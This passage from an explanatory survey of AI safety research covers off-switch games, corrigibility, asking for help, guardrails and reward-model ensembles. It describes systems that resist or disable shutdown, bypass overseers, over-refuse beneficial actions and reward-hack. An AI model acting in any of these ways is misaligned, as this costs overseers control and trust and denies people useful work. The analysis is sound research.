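where $w$ is the prior weight of the true explanation and $c_E\,w$ is the prior weight of a gloomy twin. The twin makes the same predictions as the truth until $E$ happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. While $E$ has never happened, no data can count against the twin. An agent with a high enough $\beta$ therefore always takes the twin into account and leaves $E$ to the mentor. Nobody has to describe $E$ in advance or know that it is dangerous.

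The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true explanation has a prior weight of 1% and the twin has a thousandth of that, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 99.99999%. The argument also applies to good events. If no one had heated a blue rough container before, a very pessimistic agent would leave it to the mentor. If the mentor never heated one either, the agent would probably never find out that it was safe.

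The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and an action worth half a point. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. But it probably won't take an action that the mentor would never take.

All these results assume that the true explanation is on the agent's list, and the results about performance and asking hold only in the long run. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent could be run only with a very simple list of explanations. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

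### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that can't recover from a serious mistake. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of all of them, so a high average is not enough. An agent that is 99.9% safe on every action has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 actions.

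The agent never observes these chances, but it can ask a mentor what to do, though asking isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks less and less often may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In their proof, they divide the possible situations into so many separate regions that the agent has to guess in most of them, because advice about one region doesn't help in the others.

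Two assumptions make a positive result possible. The first is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The second, called local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $x$ is the current situation and $x'$ is one where the mentor has given advice, using that advice in $x$ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

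The agent usually follows a standard learning algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. Before it acts, it looks for the nearest situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor what to do. Unlike a KWIK learner, this agent can be allowed some mistakes, because it makes them only where they are likely to do little harm.

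As the number of steps $T$ grows, the gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's tends to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. For a situation with $n$ features, the bound on the gap is proportional to

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$$

With one feature, this starts to fall after about 20 steps, but with ten it rises until $T$ is more than a billion. The number of questions hardly levels off either, since with ten features a run ten times as long may require about nine and a half times as many.

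A system can also avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. No learner can be sure of doing well by trial and error, but asking a good mentor one question solves the problem.

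Plaut and colleagues prove that a similar agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor. The guarantee against catastrophe holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, so catastrophe can be defined as reaching a situation the mentor would have avoided. An agent that rarely does so will have much the same opportunities as the mentor. The total lost reward and the number of questions both grow no faster than roughly $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which they describe as only barely slower than $T$ when there are many features. They add that the algorithm needs a lot of computation, requires a perfect way to judge similarity, and is not ready for practical use.

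These agents ask because a case is unfamiliar, which isn't quite the same as asking because explanations disagree. A blue rough container differs from every familiar container in either colour or surface, so the agent would probably ask about it. It might also ask about a blue smooth container with a new label, though A, B and C all predict that it is safe. If nobody records the age of the seals, a container with an old seal looks familiar and the agent won't ask. The agent is also only as safe as its mentor, who may share the belief that colour determines whether a container is safe.

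### When there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent without a mentor. At each step it can follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

Two theorems limit what such an agent can do. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as one that knew when to act. The agent learns nothing by abstaining, so it can't wait until it knows more.

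Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar cases and always abstains outside it. Inside the boundary, it divides the cases into small regions and acts in each one until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. The distance to the boundary is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, or about 7 for 1,000 steps and 14 for a million. The boundary can be wider for a longer run because a longer run can absorb a larger early mistake.

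That is reasonable for losses that later gains can outweigh, but no number of successful journeys makes up for a fatal crash. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model, a long enough run can make up for any mistake. The agent can also be too cautious. If blue rough containers are outside the boundary but harmless, it will refuse them for the whole run and never learn that they are harmless.

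### When refusing does harm

So far, the laboratory has lost no points by refusing a job. Now suppose the container holds medicine that must be heated before use, and the harm to patients from a refusal counts as a loss of 5 points. With a 50% risk of a burst, heating loses 4.5 points on average, so a laboratory that averages should now heat the container without a test. A laboratory that acts on the worst plausible explanation still refuses, because heating loses 9.45 points under B. If a refusal lost 10 points, that laboratory should heat the container too.

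A guardrail that only compares the risk of an action with a fixed threshold would refuse in all of these cases, because it doesn't account for the harm of refusing. Applying the same threshold to refusals wouldn't be enough, since the guardrail might then reject every option. In the slot-machine experiment, the episode ends when that happens. A car on a motorway or a surgeon in the middle of an operation can't end the task that way, so the system has to compare the harms of acting and not acting.

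Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem for their guardrails, and it is likely to get worse as developers add explanations to reduce the chance of missing the right one. Suppose the laboratory gives a weight of 0.01 to the explanation that a new kind of label makes containers burst. For a blue smooth container with that label, the averaged risk rises only from 5% to 5.9%, so a laboratory that averages still heats it. With $\alpha$ just under 0.001, however, the label explanation alone can block the heating.

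One safe test in the shielded chamber would remove that veto, because the label explanation's weight would fall to about 0.0005. If twenty harmless features each had an explanation like this, the laboratory might need twenty tests. That is practical for containers, but if nobody could test an action safely, the veto would remain until someone found other evidence or accepted a larger $\alpha$.

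## Does uncertainty about its goals make a system safer?

A system can be uncertain about what people want as well as about how the world works. Suppose a customer tells the laboratory's system to "get rid of" a batch of rough containers. This instruction is data with two competing explanations. Judging by earlier customers, there is a 60% chance that this one wants the containers scrapped and a 40% chance that this one only wants them stored. Scrapping them is worth 10 points if the customer wants that and −20 if not.

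Ratings and demonstrations can be ambiguous in the same way. Someone may prefer one answer to another because it is more accurate or because it is longer. In CoinRun, the training rewards fitted both "reach the coin" and "go to the right".

Uncertainty about its goal changes what a system does only when the system can learn more about that goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that can't learn more behaves exactly as if it were certain that each action was worth its average value. Scrapping the containers is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average, so a system that can't find out what the customer meant would leave them alone.

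### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this question with an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine both act to satisfy the person's preferences, but the machine has incomplete information about them. In their off-switch game, the machine can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

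Scrapping the customer's containers at once is worth −2 points, and switching off is worth 0. If the system waits and the customer always judges correctly, it scraps the containers only when the customer wants that, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad.

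If the customer makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e\times 20 = 6 - 14e$$

points, so it pays only while $e$ is below about 0.43. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who err less often when more is at stake. In their formula, a person allows an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 10$, the customer wrongly stops the scrapping 27% of the time and wrongly allows it 12% of the time, and waiting is worth 3.4 points.

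Sometimes a system should not defer at all. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. If designers exaggerated a system's uncertainty to make it safer, it would wait more readily but be worse at working out which action to propose. This loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the system becomes confident

The incentive to wait shrinks as the system becomes more certain that the action is good. The table shows this for increasing probabilities that the customer wants the containers scrapped.

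| Chance that the customer wants scrapping | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the customer never errs | Waiting pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

The system may also become confident without consulting the customer. Suppose it could infer what the customer meant from old emails with 97% accuracy, while a hurried customer makes the right decision only 90% of the time. Waiting for the customer to decide is worth 4.6 points, but disabling the switch, reading the emails and then deciding is worth 5.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give a system this incentive to disable its switch.

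A system that expects to learn what it needs later has a reason to avoid being switched off now. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the approach of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

Defenders reply that the system would be right to do so. If it has correctly learned what people want, a mistaken shutdown makes them worse off, as in the email example. This is a good reply if the true goal was among the system's candidates and the evidence can identify it. But people want an off switch largely in case one of those conditions fails. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. Its uncertainty gives it a reason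 to ask about the colour but not to reconsider making paperclips.

A more modest defence is that real systems will remain uncertain for a long time, so deference could still protect people in the meantime. That depends on whether the system is uncertain about the things people may need to correct.

### A wrong set of candidate goals

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a machine's incentive to obey. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is an early form of the assistance game. In the paper's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that the machine's reward function contains a sign error, which makes it count the −50 as +54.

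A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says, because that action looks better under both of the preferences the machine considers possible. It ignores an instruction to shut down for the same reason. This loses 50 points in 5% of cases, or 2.5 points on average. The person can never gain more than 2 points, so they would do better not to use the machine.

Carey then considers a machine that automatically shuts down on command. The person can order the safe action and switch off any machine that disobeys, which earns 0.9 points on average. However, a faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding it heavily for shutting down makes properly working machines shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down is fragile, because it will still avoid the switch for even a slight gain.

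Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified part works, even if their beliefs about human preferences are wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also moves away from relying on uncertainty, by giving a system separate safety objectives that always take priority over its task reward.

### When each side knows something different

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete files using newly written code. Only the person knows which operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. The table gives the points for running the code. All four combinations of operating system and code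 are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, and they earn 1 point on average. They do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 at once and waits only when the code is for version 2.0. The person knows this policy and can therefore infer which code the assistant has. The average rises to 1.75 points, although the assistant bypasses the person half the time.

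Giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always wait if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but only half the time if the person sees the whole number. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal again if the assistant can report everything it has observed, whereas a more limited channel can make it defer less.

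In these examples, the assistant bypasses the person for the person's own benefit. That makes oversight harder, because bypassing a person would no longer be clear evidence that an assistant has the wrong goal.

Researchers have begun to apply assistance games to larger problems. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an AI helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without knowing the design. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's actions, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to plan. The resulting assistants were much more effective than those trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. However, the approach needs a good model of human behaviour, and the models in earlier work could differ considerably from how real people behave.

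### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores from it. The language model may eventually exploit the reward model's errors, so that its scores rise while its answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

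An ensemble of reward models can represent several explanations of the same ratings. Suppose four reward models give an answer 4 points and a fifth gives it −1. The average is 3 and the worst case is −1. A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, such as half the variance, which gives 1. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

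$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the uncertain reward. A very large $\beta$ gives the average reward, and a very small one gives the worst case. With $\beta = 1$, the formula scores the example answer at 0.58 points, and a simple approximation to the formula gives it 1 point, as the third rule does.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and each ensemble had five smaller ones that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. When the researchers generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, ensembles improved the result by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the improvement reached 70–75%. With these wrong labels, averaging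 still led to over-optimisation, but the two more cautious rules did not.

With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human ratings. They pretrained five networks from different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two with different pretraining would choose a different best summary out of sixteen more than half the time. For the largest models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger evaluator,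 compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members did not.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to be helpful, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Training a model to write better summaries doubled their length. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to answers with lists and to longer summaries, so there was no disagreement to penalise. In the example above, if all five models wrongly give an answer 4 points, all three rules give it 4 points too.

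Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal such an error. If every judge overrates lists by 2 points, the scores look exactly as they would if lists really were 2 points better. More judges help only to the extent that their errors differ. For $J$ judges whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

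$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to $0.6\sigma^2$, but no number of judges can reduce it below $0.5\sigma^2$. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, on mathematics problems, five judges chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average at choosing correct answers.

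*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset can worsen reward hacking when a model later learns from its own new answers.

### Finding the cases that separate two goals

An ensemble doesn't add any information about what people want. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, can happen if the training data are consistent with two substantially different goals. Sometimes the data do contain cases that distinguish the goals, but too few to have much effect.

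Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one task, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most about 1% of the available reward, so ordinary training may not correct the mistake.

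The proposed remedy uses regret, how much less reward an agent gets in a maze than the best possible agent would. An adversary chooses the mazes where regret is highest, so an agent that ignores the cheese gets more training in mazes where ignoring it fails. With an ideal adversary, an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward, whatever mixture of mazes it later meets.

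In the experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% of mazes to have the cheese elsewhere, while every regret-based method worked with 1%. Results were weaker in a task with keys and chests, where one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. That method had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts, which rarely came close to that score.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare cases. This assumption is reasonable for cheese in a maze, but for an ambiguous instruction it requires somebody to say what the customer wanted.

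### Rejecting what a plausible reading forbids

A system can avoid actions that might be badly wrong even if nobody has told it what a customer wants. Bengio and colleagues propose that a guardrail should reject an action if it is harmful under at least one sufficiently plausible reading of an instruction. They apply the same worst-case rule to explanations of the world.

A guardrail against misread instructions can make a system much less useful. Suppose 95% of customers who write "get rid of" want their containers scrapped. Scrapping them at once is worth 8.5 points on average, but a guardrail that rejects any action that would be a mistake under a reading with a weight above 3% will block it. Over 100 such instructions, the guardrail avoids five mistakes that would have lost 100 points in total, but forgoes the 950 points from customers who wanted scrapping.

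Asking the customer avoids most of this loss. If the customer answers correctly 95% of the time, asking is worth about 9 points, slightly more than scrapping the containers at once. The system can store the containers while it waits, since the customer can still have them scrapped later. But asking takes the customer's time, so it is better on average than scrapping them at once only if that time is worth less than about half a point.

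Agents can learn to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask a person for help when they lack information they need. Rewarding useful questions during training made agents' questions more relevant and helped them uncover more of the missing information, including on tasks they had not trained on. Agents that asked better questions also completed more tasks.

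A higher threshold would make the guardrail less restrictive, but it would protect fewer customers who mean something unusual. Even at 3%, the guardrail would allow scrapping if only 2% of customers wanted their containers stored, and those customers would lose them.
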